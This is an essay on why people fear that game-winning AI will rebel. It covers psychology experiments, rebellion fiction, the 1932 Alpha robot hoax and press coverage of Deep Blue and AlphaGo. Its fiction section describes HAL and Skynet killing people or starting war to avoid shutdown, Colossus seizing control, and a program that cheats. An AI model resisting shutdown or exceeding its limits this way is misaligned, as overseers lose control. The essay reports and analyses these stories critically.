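### Robots that can disobey

Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, tested the effect of control directly. Their American participants watched videos of robots performing tasks. One group learned that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, while the other learned that they could only follow commands. The first group felt more of both kinds of threat from robots in general, viewed them more negatively and was more opposed to robotics research. Statistically, both kinds of threat helped explain the difference in attitudes,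 and realistic threat was often the stronger factor.

Złotowski and colleagues told participants that the robots could disobey orders. A robot that can do this is much closer to a rebellious one than a robot that is good at tennis. Someone watching a Go match isn't told that the machine can disobey, and would feel the same alarm only if they assumed, unprompted, that its ability implies a will.

Other work also links threat to a loss of control. *Stay back, clever thing!* (Liebold, Ohler and Stein, 2019) found in a study of 125 people that both control over the situation and beliefs about human uniqueness predicted how threatening autonomous technology seemed. PsyPost's *As robots threaten our jobs and identity people seek comfort* describes research in which exposure to highly capable robots reduced people's sense of personal mastery. This in turn increased their wish for clear social rankings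 among humans, which has little to do with fighting machines.

Autonomy doesn't always turn people against a robot. In the experiment behind *Robocalypse?*, 163 German university students read descriptions of a robot called VIVA with high or low autonomy. Those who read about high autonomy did not report more conflicting thoughts and feelings. They felt more torn about the robot than the other students did, but that difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers added a control variable to the analysis.

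### When losing to a machine hurts less

People may also find it easier to lose to a machine than to another person. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, reported on studies in which participants imagined a company replacing its staff. When they imagined being on the staff themselves, only 40% preferred a human replacement to a robot. They reacted more negatively to robots only when other people's jobs were at stake. The magazine's explanation is that people judge their own worth by comparison with other people, so being replaced by a robot reflects less on their talent.

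A similar effect appears with generative AI, which produces text and images. *Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence?* (Reich and Teeny, 2025) reports that people who saw creative work and believed an AI had made it became more confident in their own creativity than people who believed a human peer had made it. Reich and Teeny attribute this to social comparison. The comparison presumably reassures people only while they think little of the machine's work, so it would not reassure a Go champion who has just lost four games out of five to a machine.

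### Redefining what is human

A group that compares badly with another in one respect can respond by placing more value on qualities in which it compares well. Social identity theory calls this social creativity. Cha, Baek and colleagues (2020), in *Compensating for the loss of human distinctiveness*, looked for this response after AI's victory at Go. In a preliminary study, they found that the human champion's defeat threatened people's view of humanity as rational and refined.

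In three further studies, Cha and colleagues prompted some participants to compare humans with machines. These participants tended, more than a control group, to rate qualities such as emotional responsiveness as uniquely human or as areas in which humans are superior. In a fourth study, people who felt that humans had lost their distinctness in the threatened qualities placed more value on the alternative ones.

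Santoro and Monin found much the same pattern in *The AI Effect* (2023), which reports five studies with 5,111 participants. They first identified traits that people think AI shares with humans, such as using logic and language, and traits that people consider distinctively human, such as having a personality. According to Stanford GSB, the business school where the work began, they then had about 800 people read an article on either the AI revolution or the remarkable attributes of trees, and rate how essential each of 20 traits is to being human. The people who read about AI gave higher ratings to distinctively human traits, such as morality and relationships, than the people who read about trees.

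People could also protect their distinctness by placing less value on the abilities machines have. Xu et al. (2025) proposed that people who see a lot of agency (the capacity to think and act) in robots may come to regard agency as less important to being human. Either response would let people keep seeing humans as special without believing that machines are dangerous.

### The 1960s: from intelligence to emotion

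The same change seems to have happened on a larger scale half a century before AlphaGo. In *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, Hong (2004) argues that during that decade people came to value emotion, rather than intelligence, as the core of humanity. In the older view, put most clearly by Descartes, reasoning set humans apart from animals, which could feel but not think. Computers made this view harder to defend. American manufacturers used seven general-purpose digital computers in 1951 and 7,500 ten years later, and researchers were announcing machines that could learn, translate and recognise speech.

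Some writers accepted that the boundary between humans and machines was disappearing. The historian Bruce Mazlish wrote in 1967 that Copernicus, Darwin and Freud had each removed a supposed gap between humans and the rest of nature, and that this one would go next. Others moved the boundary. The mathematician Jacob Bronowski granted that a computer could decide not to repeat an action because it had hit someone, since the computer could calculate the collision. He thought only a human could decide not to repeat the action because it had embarrassed someone.

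Hong's evidence comes from books, articles and films, so it shows what writers were arguing more than what the public believed. Computers were also only one cause of the change, since the threat of nuclear war made many people distrust cold calculation. The change was far from universal. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, and the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn continued to treat emotion as a source of bad decisions. Still, Hong's account and the later experiments support the same conclusion, which makes it less likely that the response is a product of one questionnaire or one decade.

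Defining humanity by feeling may restore people's pride but make machines seem more frightening, because an intelligent machine then becomes a mind without feeling. Hong quotes the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who wrote in 1963 that machines that really thought as people do would be no more frightening than people. He worried about computer intelligence because it had no emotional basis, which he thought would matter greatly if computers made social decisions. In 1997, Krauthammer expressed a more dramatic form of the same worry when he described his fear of machines with logic and a will but no feelings. No experiment described here tested whether redefining humanity increases fear, so the connection is a plausible guess.

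Emotion may not reliably set people apart from machines either, now that chatbots can sound warm and sympathetic. Waytz (2014) found that people were more willing to give robots jobs that require emotion if the robots appeared to convey more of it. *AI-induced dehumanization* reports that when machines showed social and emotional abilities, people credited them with a humanlike mind, and then saw actual people as less human and treated them worse. The effect weakened when the machines had abilities no human could have. Santoro and Monin leave open whether people will get used to advances in AI or keep finding new ways to set themselves apart.

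### How Go players responded

Go players had more to lose from AlphaGo than most people, and many responded by asking what they could do with it. When AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui became public in January 2016, an editorial in the journal Nature compared such a machine to an oracle whose pronouncements people would have to believe. Minocher found that players were less impressed and that Fan Hui was not the opponent who mattered to them. On the forum Minocher studied, one player asked what AlphaGo could do for the game. The most popular reply suggested using it to analyse endgames, create practice problems and help amateurs review their own games.

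The American Go Association also interviewed chess grandmasters, who had for years faced programs stronger than themselves. One said he might once have had seven or eight players helping him prepare, but no longer needed them because a computer could answer his questions. The grandmasters expected the role of experts to change, but told Go players not to be afraid.

DeepMind never released AlphaGo, so players needed other programs to use in this way. In October 2017, the Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto calculated that reproducing the training of AlphaGo's latest version would take him about 1,700 years on ordinary hardware, so he asked others to share the work. By February 2021, volunteers' computers had produced more than 21 million self-play games for his program, Leela Zero.

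Minocher cites a study by Shin and colleagues (2021) of 1.3 million moves by professional players, which compared South Koreans who could use AI programs with others who could not because of military service. Only those with access improved, and they did so after open programs let them examine how the AI evaluated moves, not after just seeing AlphaGo's moves.

This fits the experiments on control, since a program that players can question and switch off is easier to treat as a tool. But forum posts don't measure how threatened players felt, and one player complained that AI's mastery had taken away his interest in playing. Lee said something similar when he retired.

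### What would connect threat to rebellion

None of these experiments shows that people who feel threatened by a capable machine expect it to rebel. The researchers measured perceived threats to human standing, safety or resources, and few studies of this kind include questions about rebellion. The closest item in Yogeeswaran and colleagues' questionnaire is the statement that robots will threaten human safety and wellbeing in the long run. Someone could agree with it while thinking of factory accidents, or of military robots that follow orders. The team also averaged responses to that item with others, including one on job losses, so the average can rise even if nobody becomes more worried about safety.

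A study of whether being outperformed by machines makes people fear rebellion would have to ask about rebellion directly. Participants could estimate how likely machines are to act against people and take control, without anyone ordering them to, within a stated number of years. They would need separate questions about unemployment, accidents and misuse of AI, because any of these can lead someone to call AI dangerous. They would also have to say whether they think the winning program is intelligent in general and whether it has aims of its own, so that researchers could see how far they follow the inference from winning to rebellion.

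The experiment would then have to vary the win. One group could watch a program beat a champion, a second could watch it lose, and a third could watch one human beat another. If only the first group came to expect rebellion, the program's win would be the cause. To test whether this fear depends on believing that the program has a will, the researchers could tell half of each group that the program can only choose legal moves. If this removed the fear of rebellion but not the blow to human pride, the two reactions would be separate.

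Such a study would need many participants, since a single match probably changes such beliefs only slightly. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 390 people in each, nearly five times as many as Yogeeswaran and colleagues had. They would also have to repeat the questions some weeks later to distinguish alarm that fades within days from a lasting belief that machines will turn on people.

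## Stories of machines that turn on their makers

Writers who want a capable machine to revolt have had to invent a reason, because a lost match or hurt pride doesn't explain why a machine would attack anyone. They have been inventing such reasons for two centuries, so someone who watched AlphaGo win and wondered what it might do next already had several answers to choose from, though most of them fit a game program badly.

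### Why fictional machines revolt

Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) is probably the best-known story of this kind, though its creature is living rather than mechanical. Victor Frankenstein makes it from parts of corpses and abandons it in horror. The creature learns to speak and read, but people attack it on sight. It kills Frankenstein's young brother, then offers to leave humanity alone if Frankenstein makes it a companion. Frankenstein begins making one but destroys it, and the creature kills again. It acts out of rejection, which it can feel because it has human needs.

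The robots in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) rebel over their work. Čapek introduced the word "robot", which comes from the Czech for compulsory labour, according to the Science Museum's *The Mechanical Man at Olympia Circus*. His robots are flesh and blood, and a factory sells them as cheap workers and later as soldiers. One of the factory's scientists alters some of them to be more like people, and they come to resent taking orders from humans. The robots kill every human except a builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands, as they do.

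Ambrose Bierce's "Moxon's Master", a story from the 1890s, is about a machine that plays chess. According to *Fictional Computers and Their Themes* (Ascher, 1962), a survey of science fiction for the magazine Computers and Automation, the automaton strangles its maker in anger at being checkmated. Bierce's machine is dangerous because it has a temper and loses, whereas people worried about Deep Blue and AlphaGo because they won.

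In 1863, Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, published a letter called "Darwin among the Machines", which treats machines as a new kind of life. According to an Ars Technica article quoted in Slashdot's *161 Years Ago, a New Zealand Sheep Farmer Predicted AI Doom*, he sorted machines into genera and sub-genera and compared the watch's descent from bulky medieval clocks to the evolution of smaller animals. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), a philosopher warns that machines may evolve consciousness, enslave people and replace them, so the citizens destroy every machine invented in the previous 300 years. Butler's machines don't need emotions such as hatred to replace people, because people breed them by improving whatever is useful. But people also decide which machines to keep, and Deep Blue was dismantled even though it had won.

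In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), HAL 9000, the computer that runs a spaceship, beats the astronaut Frank Poole at chess and later kills him and most of the crew. HAL revolts because it reads the astronauts' lips, learns that they may disconnect it, and decides that they are a danger to the mission, not because it won at chess. It is able to revolt because it understands speech, controls the ship and has aims beyond chess, and a viewer could not infer any of these from the game.

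Skynet, the American defence network in *The Terminator* (1984), becomes self-aware and treats all humans as a threat. In the 1991 sequel, it starts a nuclear war when its operators try to switch it off. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (2019) describes this as the typical theme of films and shows about AI going wrong.

Other fictional computers do harm by carrying out their assignments. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the United States gives a computer control of its nuclear missiles, and the computer takes over the world to end war. *Classification Schemas* identifies the same goal in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), whose robots must protect people from harm and end up forbidding them to do almost anything.

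The computer in *WarGames* (1983) is the closest of these machines to a real game program. A teenager breaks into a military computer and starts what he thinks is a game, Global Thermonuclear War. The computer keeps playing to win and tries to find the launch codes for real missiles. It stops only after it plays noughts and crosses against itself repeatedly and learns that some games have no winner. It has no grievance and no fear of being switched off. Like Deep Blue, it tries to win, but its possible moves include launching missiles, a danger that the mathematician Norbert Wiener had raised in 1960.

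Most of these plots need a machine that already has feelings, general understanding or a wish to survive, and winning a game is not evidence of any of these. The *WarGames* plot needs only a machine with a badly chosen objective and access to the outside world. Scholars who take AI risk seriously tend to focus on this kind of danger. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) observes that most of them reject the *Terminator* uprising and emphasise AI that is indifferent to people rather than hostile.

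Writers have also imagined capable computers that never rebel. In "The 64-Square Madhouse", one of the stories Ascher describes, a computer enters an international chess tournament. Its programmer adjusts it between games to exploit the next opponent's weaknesses, much as IBM's team later did with Deep Blue. In another, a draughts program sometimes cheats when it is about to lose, because its builder programmed it to. Ascher thought in 1962 that rebellion was no longer a major theme, and that most stories about computers stressed people's responsibility for decisions. But she suspected that the public still feared rebellion, and cited a newspaper editorial that reassured readers that "one can always pull out the plug." In later stories, HAL, Colossus and Skynet all act against people who try to shut them down.

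### Asimov's reply

Isaac Asimov was tired of robots that destroyed their makers. He called the expectation that they would do so the "Frankenstein complex", and gave it to many of the human characters in his own stories. In the introduction to *The Rest of the Robots* (1964), he argued that engineers would build safeguards into a robot just as knife-makers put handles on knives. His safeguards were the Three Laws of Robotics, which he first set out in full in 1942:

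1. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, unless this conflicts with the First or Second Law.

The order of the Laws rules out the usual motives for revolt. A robot that obeys the Second Law cannot go on strike like Čapek's workers, and one that ranks its own survival last has no reason to kill someone trying to switch it off. Ascher quotes the anthologist Groff Conklin, who credited the Laws with making non-rebellious robots much more familiar in science fiction.

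Asimov's plots depend on the Laws going wrong. In "Runaround" (1942), two engineers on Mercury send a robot to fetch selenium from a dangerous pool. The robot's makers have strengthened its Third Law because it is expensive, and one of the engineers gives the order casually, which weakens the Second. As the robot approaches the pool, the danger increases until the two Laws balance, and it circles the pool at that distance. One of the engineers has to risk his own life to trigger the First Law.

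The First Law can itself lead robots to take over. If a robot may not allow harm through inaction, and people keep harming themselves, the safest course may be to take decisions away from them, as Williamson's robots do. Kanta Dihal, who studies stories about AI at the University of Cambridge, calls the Laws "a storytelling device" in the university's *From Homer to HAL*, and found it slightly terrifying that a US Navy report had referred to them. Asimov also conceded more to the fear of rebellion than his reassurance suggests, because his robots, unlike Deep Blue, have minds that could rebel and need rules to stop them.

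### Hopes that turn into fears

In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), Dihal and the philosopher Stephen Cave surveyed 300 works, both fiction and non-fiction. They sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear:

| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
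| Gratification: AI fulfils one's desires | Alienation: people become redundant to each other |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: AI turns against people |

In this scheme, a hope turns into its matching fear when people lose control of the machines. A robot army, for example, offers dominance while it obeys, and the fear is that it will stop obeying and rise up. Uprising is only one of the four fears, and Lee Sedol's remark about an entity that cannot be defeated sounds more like a fear of obsolescence. The survey shows that these ideas recur in stories and commentary, but it cannot show how many people hold them.

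Cave and Dihal (2018), in *The automaton chronicles*, had already suggested why rebellion recurs in these stories. People want machines to be perfect servants, soldiers and even lovers. Such machines would need intellect and the ability to act, which amounts to having minds of their own, yet people want them to remain "superhuman in capacity, but subhuman in status." In a Cambridge lecture, Dihal makes the point in terms of autonomy, saying that the qualities that would let a machine fulfil these hopes would also let it choose not to.

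This explains *R.U.R.* and HAL well, and it may be right about a machine that could do everything a human servant does. It doesn't apply to a game program such as AlphaGo, which could not decide whether to play. Fictional machines with superhuman skills can often refuse orders, so a spectator who grew up with these stories may assume that any real machine with such a skill can too.

### The robot that shot its inventor

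In the autumn of 1932, newspapers across the United States reported that a robot had turned on its inventor. Harry May, who was British, had been exhibiting Alpha, a metal man that could fire a pistol. Gizmodo's *Alpha the Robot Shoots His Inventor (1932)* retells the sensational version, which appeared in papers such as Utah's Ogden Standard-Examiner. In that version, the two-ton robot rises without an order, ignores May's shouts to drop the gun and shoots him, shattering the bones in his hand. While a doctor treats him, May says he had always felt Alpha would turn on him some day.

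*Shot by Robot* (1932), in New Zealand's King Country Chronicle, describes an accident instead. May was loading a blank cartridge in front of an audience at an electrical exhibition in Brighton, with his hand near a hole in the barrel that let the gas escape, when the gun went off and burned him. The Chronicle calls the burn severe, while Slate's *A Robot Has Shot Its Master* (2011) calls it minor and says the gun went off as May placed it in the robot's hand. In neither account did Alpha get up, disobey or fire a bullet at anyone.

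Alpha could not have decided to do so. In 1934, Time's *Science* pages reported May's explanation that Alpha's answers were 20 or 30 recordings on wax cylinders, and that people had to word their questions exactly right. *Alpha* (2013), a page on a website about the history of robots, concludes that a hidden assistant almost certainly operated the machine. May denied this, but the page dismisses his technical explanation as showmanship.

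The act made it easy to tell the story as a revolt. According to the Chronicle, Alpha usually warned May, as he loaded the gun, "Mind, or I will blow your hand off", and was saying those words when the gun went off. May told the reporter he would continue the demonstrations, because stopping would make it seem that Alpha had become his master. He also had an interest in publicity, since, according to Gizmodo's *Alpha the Robot (1932)*, Alpha had appeared at that year's London Radio Exhibition as a stunt for the radio valve maker Mullard.

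American editorial writers made the comparison with Frankenstein. Slate quotes a Louisiana editorial of 27 September, which said life had imitated art, and a piece by Bruce Catton in an Ohio paper the next day. But Gizmodo's *Our Dread of Robots (1932)* quotes the Louisiana paper in nearly the same words that Slate attributes to Catton. The two papers were probably running the same syndicated column, so counting the papers that printed the comparison would overstate how many writers thought of it.

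Slate connects the story's success with the Great Depression, when American unemployment reached nearly 25% and robots symbolized lost jobs. The American Federation of Musicians ran newspaper advertisements in which menacing robots represented recorded music. Fear of losing work could plausibly have made a story about violence easier to accept, though nobody asked readers in 1932 whether they believed the report.

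In 1979, a one-ton robot killed Robert Williams at a Ford plant. According to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*, he was fetching a part from a storage bin when the robot's arm struck him on the head. His family argued that the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise, and a jury ordered the robot's manufacturer to pay them $10 million. A machine that moves heavy parts without detecting people can kill without a motive, even when it works as designed.

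### Whether fiction changes what people think

Stories supply the motive for rebellion, so they may also cause the fear of it. In a passage quoted by the Estonian think tank ICDS (2018), Paul Scharre, a specialist in autonomous weapons, has wondered whether people would fear such weapons at all if James Cameron had never made the *Terminator* films.

Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested a version of this idea in 2018 and described the results for the politics site Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons and which popular films and series they had seen. Several of the titles featured killer robots. Half the sample answered the film questions first, which reminded them of the stories. Young and Carpenter also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" made people more hostile to them.

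Neither the reminder nor the label had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and even more opposed if they had answered the film questions first. But this held only for the most devoted viewers. When respondents explained their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or tactical reasons.

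Young and Carpenter randomised the order of the questions, but not how many films people had watched over their lives. Devoted viewers may differ from others in ways that also affect their views on weapons. The weak result for everyone else doesn't rule out an influence from fiction, because almost every American already knows what a Terminator is, and a reminder adds little to a lifetime of exposure. Researchers have no comparable group of Americans who grew up without these stories. The study also measured opposition to a weapon, and people can oppose a weapon without expecting it to rebel.

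Research on older adults suggests the opposite. Sundar, Waddell and Jung (2016), in *The Hollywood robot syndrome*, surveyed 379 people with an average age of 66 and found that those who recalled more films with robots were less anxious about robots. People who recalled humanlike robots, or robots they felt sorry for, also had more positive attitudes. *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes* reports a similar preliminary finding, with *Wall-E* and *Bicentennial Man* among the films associated with warmer views.

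That result is weaker than it sounds. According to Penn State, where the researchers worked, participants could list up to three films, and 160 recalled one, 129 recalled two and 90 recalled three. Those are all 379 participants, so the study could not compare viewers with people who remembered no robot films. People who already like robots may also remember more films about them. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that watching robots on screen simply makes people afraid.

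People's views of AI may depend more on how realistic they find the films than on how many they have seen. Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,222 Americans for *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*. Those who thought entertainment depicted AI realistically were more likely to see AIs as emotional partners or apocalyptic robots than as job-takers or surveillance tools. The films may have persuaded them, or people who already expected an apocalypse may have found the films convincing.

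Interviews suggest that films have a subtler influence, giving people images of a bad future with AI. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 university students in Budapest, half before ChatGPT appeared and half after. They asked each student to imagine a very bad future with AI and a very good one, and asked separately what the student thought would happen. The students imagined bad futures easily, and many thought first of *The Terminator*. One described a civil war of humans against robots and added that it was probably from a film whose title he couldn't remember. Their descriptions of good futures were short and vague, such as better healthcare.

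The students mostly didn't expect the films to come true, though they thought milder versions of the problems might. Vicsek and Pinter therefore separate what people can imagine from what they consider likely. That distinction also matters for reactions to a match. If a journalist asks a spectator what AlphaGo's win might lead to, a robot war is the easiest answer to give, but it may not reflect what the spectator expects.

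### Is the rebellion story Western?

Some commentators regard the rebellious robot as a Western invention. They usually argue that in Christianity only God may create life, so a person who makes an artificial being will be punished, as Frankenstein is. They contrast this with Japanese Shinto, in which objects can have spirits and a thinking machine is therefore less unnatural. The standard example is Osamu Tezuka's *Astro Boy*, a manga begun in 1952 about a robot boy who protects people.

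Stories from China and Korea can support the argument too. In the *Liezi*, a classical Daoist text, a craftsman shows King Mu of Zhou an artificial man that sings and dances. When it winks at the king's concubines, the king is furious, and he calms down only when the craftsman takes it apart to prove that it is made of leather, wood and glue. In a segment of the South Korean film *Doomsday Book* (2012), a robot in a Buddhist temple attains enlightenment. Its manufacturer considers it a threat to humanity and wants to destroy it, but the robot harms nobody. In both stories, a lifelike machine alarms people even though it never revolts.

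But East Asian writers have also told stories of rebellion. In Japanese picture scrolls several centuries old, discarded household tools come to life and take revenge on people. Tezuka himself wrote an *Astro Boy* story in which robots rise against human oppression, and a Tokyo theatre staged *R.U.R.* in 1924. The idea also appears in the Americas. In the *Popol Vuh*, the sacred book of the K'iche' Maya, grinding stones and cooking pots attack their owners. Western storytellers have also imagined many loyal machines, from the golden handmaidens who help the god Hephaestus in the *Iliad* to C-3PO in *Star Wars*.

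Surveys also fit the argument poorly. In 2007, Christoph Bartneck and colleagues compared attitudes to robots in seven countries, including Japan and the United States. The Americans were the most positive, and the Japanese were less positive than the stereotype suggests. About half the participants came from online communities devoted to Aibo, Sony's robot dog, so they don't represent their countries. Still, the result is the opposite of what we would expect if the West simply feared robots and the East trusted them.

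National traditions are also hard to separate now. Vicsek and Pinter cite cross-national research finding that Western science fiction has influence all over the world, and that distinct local features are most visible in certain Asian countries. The South Koreans who worried about machines taking over in March 2016 had grown up with Hollywood films as well as their own stories. Their alarm shows that an East Asian upbringing does not prevent the fear, but it does not show which of these influences produced it.

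## What companies staged, newspapers printed and polls found

Most people hear about a program's win from the company that built it or from journalists, and either can exaggerate the result. This happened with the first famous win, in 1962, when Arthur Samuel's checkers program beat a player named Robert Nealey.

### The 1962 checkers game

Samuel worked for IBM, which had already used the program for publicity. The program first appeared on television in February 1956. IBM's president, Thomas Watson, arranged a showing for shareholders and predicted that it would raise the share price by 15 points. The price rose by that much.

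Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman were preparing *Computers and Thought*, the first collection of AI research, and asked Samuel for a paper with his program's best game in an appendix. Samuel wanted a strong opponent for this game and chose Nealey, a blind player from Stamford, Connecticut. Although IBM had been retreating from AI since about 1960, its Research News promoted the game, calling Nealey a former Connecticut champion and "one of the nation's foremost players."

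Jonathan Schaeffer, who led the team behind the later checkers program Chinook, investigated this claim in his book *One Jump Ahead* (1997). The University of Alberta reprints his account on its web page *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*. Nealey won the Connecticut title in 1966, four years after the game. He had not played in the US championship or other leading events, and seems to have earned his reputation by beating local players.

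Schaeffer also had Chinook analyse the game. In checkers, a piece that reaches the far side of the board becomes a king and can move backwards, so good players keep some pieces on their own back row to block opposing pieces. On his 16th move, Nealey moved his last guard off that row. Until then the game had been a draw, and one other move would have kept it a draw.

The program then made a similar mistake. On its 25th move it weakened its own back row, which gave Nealey a chance to get a king and draw. In his notes, Samuel called this move a masterstroke that made the win certain. Nealey missed his chance, and afterwards he praised the machine for playing "a perfect ending without one misstep." Neither Samuel nor Nealey had noticed the error, so journalists were unlikely to notice it.

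According to Schaeffer, the public in 1962 saw the result as a challenge to human intellectual superiority and wondered how soon computers would be smarter than people. He sums up the mood as "Paranoia." But he wrote 35 years later and parodied the news stories instead of quoting them, so his account is much better evidence about the game than about public opinion.

The program did much worse in later games. Nealey won a six-game rematch by post, with one win and five draws. In 1966, IBM sponsored the world championship match on condition that both finalists also play Samuel's program, which lost all eight of its games.

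The exaggeration lasted anyway. In 1979, Omni magazine claimed that computers had become unbeatable at checkers several years earlier. In 1992, Schaeffer asked a member of Canada's main science funding body why it had refused to pay for his checkers research. The man replied by asking whether Samuel hadn't solved the game thirty years before. According to the University of Alberta page, this belief led researchers to neglect checkers for more than 25 years. Exaggerating a machine's win can make people complacent as well as afraid, and it can mislead specialists, not only newspaper readers.

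### How IBM staged the 1997 match

By 1997 IBM had a machine, Deep Blue, that could beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. IBM organised their match, publicised it heavily and turned it into a television event. It put up $700,000 for the winner and $400,000 for the loser. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, officiated.

Hoekenga describes the playing room, on the 35th floor of a Manhattan office building, as a studio set made to look like a professor's study on television. It had bookshelves, wing-backed chairs, an oriental rug and a model sailboat. A Russian flag and an American flag stood on the table. Deep Blue's two refrigerator-sized towers were out of sight, so viewers saw two men facing each other across a chessboard. Three grandmasters commented for an audience of 500 in the basement, CNN broadcast hourly updates, and millions followed IBM's webcast.

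Newsweek called the match "the brain's last stand" on the cover of its 5 May issue, before anyone knew who would win. The phrase implied that if Kasparov lost, human minds would have nothing left to defend.

Kasparov himself had encouraged this view. After beating one of Deep Blue's predecessors in 1989, he said that a computer able to beat the world champion could also read the best books, write the best plays and know everything about history and people. He meant that such a computer was impossible. But because he had tied chess to these other abilities, his own defeat seemed to show that a computer now had them too, although Deep Blue had none of them.

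IBM made Deep Blue seem more mysterious by refusing to release printouts of its analysis when Kasparov demanded them after the second game. Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster on the IBM team, later explained that nobody would expect a human opponent to reveal his thinking during a match. That is a reasonable rule for a competition, but by following it, IBM treated Deep Blue as a person with private thoughts when people most wanted to know how it worked. IBM handed over the printouts the day after the match ended.

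IBM presented the match as a duel between man and machine, but nothing in its staging suggested that Deep Blue might attack anyone. The company was selling computers and had no reason to frighten its customers. Commentators such as Charles Krauthammer introduced the idea that the machine was dangerous.

### AlphaGo in the press

Some news stories about the AlphaGo match went straight from the board game to machines taking over the world. Michigan Public, an American radio station, published *Computer beats human in Go* after Lee Sedol lost the first game. The article opens with the science-fiction prediction that intelligent machines will "take over the world," then says the match is not exactly a prequel to *The Terminator*. A picture caption says AlphaGo's win probably won't lead to the scene shown, but adds, "Or will it?"

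The rest of the article is much calmer. Arend Hintze, a biologist and computer scientist at Michigan State University, says that the computers that beat people at chess and Jeopardy! are single-purpose machines, and that he is trying something different by evolving a digital brain. Readers would have to get past the headline, a question about whether to be "scared or excited", and reach the interview to learn why a win at a game differs from general intelligence.

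News from South Korea also changed when other outlets repeated it. New Scientist quoted Jeong Ahram, the main Go reporter at the newspaper JoongAng Ilbo, as saying that the night after the first game was "very gloomy" and that many people drank alcohol. Gizmodo repeated the quotation in an article about Koreans' fear of a machine takeover and added "TERMINATOR!" Jeong's remark describes people who were sad about losing, as they might be after a football match.

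The South China Morning Post's *Now it's personal* uses the same remark and cites a Korean headline about the "Horrifying Evolution" of AI, but it is mainly about the worry that South Korea was falling behind China and the United States in developing the technology. People who believe that machines will rebel don't usually demand that their own country build them faster, so some of the Korean alarm was evidently about losing an industrial race.

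Chinese newspapers were more likely than American ones to present AlphaGo as unthreatening, even though people in China followed the match intensely. The difference may come from cultural attitudes to machines or from how people in each country understand Go. Lee's nationality could also have mattered, since Chinese readers were not watching a compatriot lose. Coverage of AlphaGo's 2017 victory over Ke Jie, the Chinese champion, would help separate these explanations. The calmer Chinese coverage and the gloom in Seoul suggest that East Asia had no single reaction to the program.

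### Thirty years of the New York Times

In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) measured how often themes appeared in New York Times coverage of AI, something a few striking articles can't show. They collected everything the newspaper published from January 1986 to May 2016, more than three million articles, and kept the paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", just over 8,000 in all.

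Three paid online workers read each paragraph. They rated how closely it related to AI and how optimistic or pessimistic it was, and marked which hopes and concerns from a list it expressed. One concern on the list was loss of control, which the researchers defined as people losing control of powerful AI systems, giving Skynet as an example.

The workers found only 231 mentions of loss of control in thirty years, but the share of AI articles mentioning it more than tripled between the 1980s and the most recent years. The number of articles about AI also rose steeply from late 2009, so a regular reader would have come across the idea far more often than the tripled share alone suggests.

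Even so, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period, and both kinds grew more common after 2009. Hopes for AI in healthcare increased, as did the fear of losing control of it.

The figure of 231 is probably somewhat too high, because Fast and Horvitz counted a concern if even one of the three workers ticked it. They checked this rule on another concern, military uses of AI. With one vote, 81% of the paragraphs counted did express the concern. Requiring two votes removed all the errors but missed 41% of the genuine cases. If the rule worked equally well for loss of control, about 44 of the 231 mentions were mistakes. Such mistakes could explain the rise only if the workers made more of them with recent articles than with old ones.

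The study gives little support to the idea that game victories caused the increase. Chess was one of the subjects most closely associated with AI in the Times in the late 1990s, as one would expect after Deep Blue. But the article that Fast and Horvitz quote as an example of fear about losing control, published in 2009, is about a debate among computer scientists rather than a game. The scientists were discussing whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control. Horvitz had co-chaired the group, which met at Asilomar in California, and a front-page story about the meeting appeared shortly before AI coverage began to climb. Fast and Horvitz also quote a 2015 article on Elon Musk's and Stephen Hawking's worries, but as an example of a separate concern, that machines lack morality.

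Newspapers may have written more about losing control of AI because researchers were discussing it publicly. AlphaGo beat Lee less than three months before the data end, too late to explain a trend already under way.

Fast and Horvitz also looked for the trend outside the newspaper. They trained a program on the labelled Times paragraphs to recognise fear of losing control, then ran it on Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned artificial intelligence. The share of posts expressing the fear followed a similar path, so the trend is less likely to reflect only the tastes of Times editors. But Reddit users discuss the news and were probably responding to the same warnings.

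### A tweet in 2017 and a broken finger in 2022

Musk provides an unusually direct link between a game and a warning about AI. On 11 August 2017, a bot from OpenAI, which he had co-founded, beat the professional player Danil Ishutin at one-on-one Dota 2. Musk announced the win on Twitter and called the game vastly more complex than chess or Go. The same evening he posted a picture of a poster that read "In the end the machines will win" and wrote that people should worry about AI safety, saying that AI posed "vastly more risk than North Korea".

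Musk had called AI humanity's biggest existential threat in 2014, and a month before the Dota match he had urged American state governors to regulate it. The match gave him an audience for an opinion he already held. Other players soon beat the bot with odd tactics, such as luring away the computer-controlled soldiers that fight for each side. These defeats make the bot poor evidence for Musk's general warning, but they don't refute it, because it never depended on the bot.

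In July 2022, an accident at a chess tournament in Moscow caused alarm for a different reason. A robot arm playing against several children gripped a seven-year-old boy's finger and broke it. A video shows adults rushing to free his hand. Russian chess officials said the boy had moved before the robot finished its turn.

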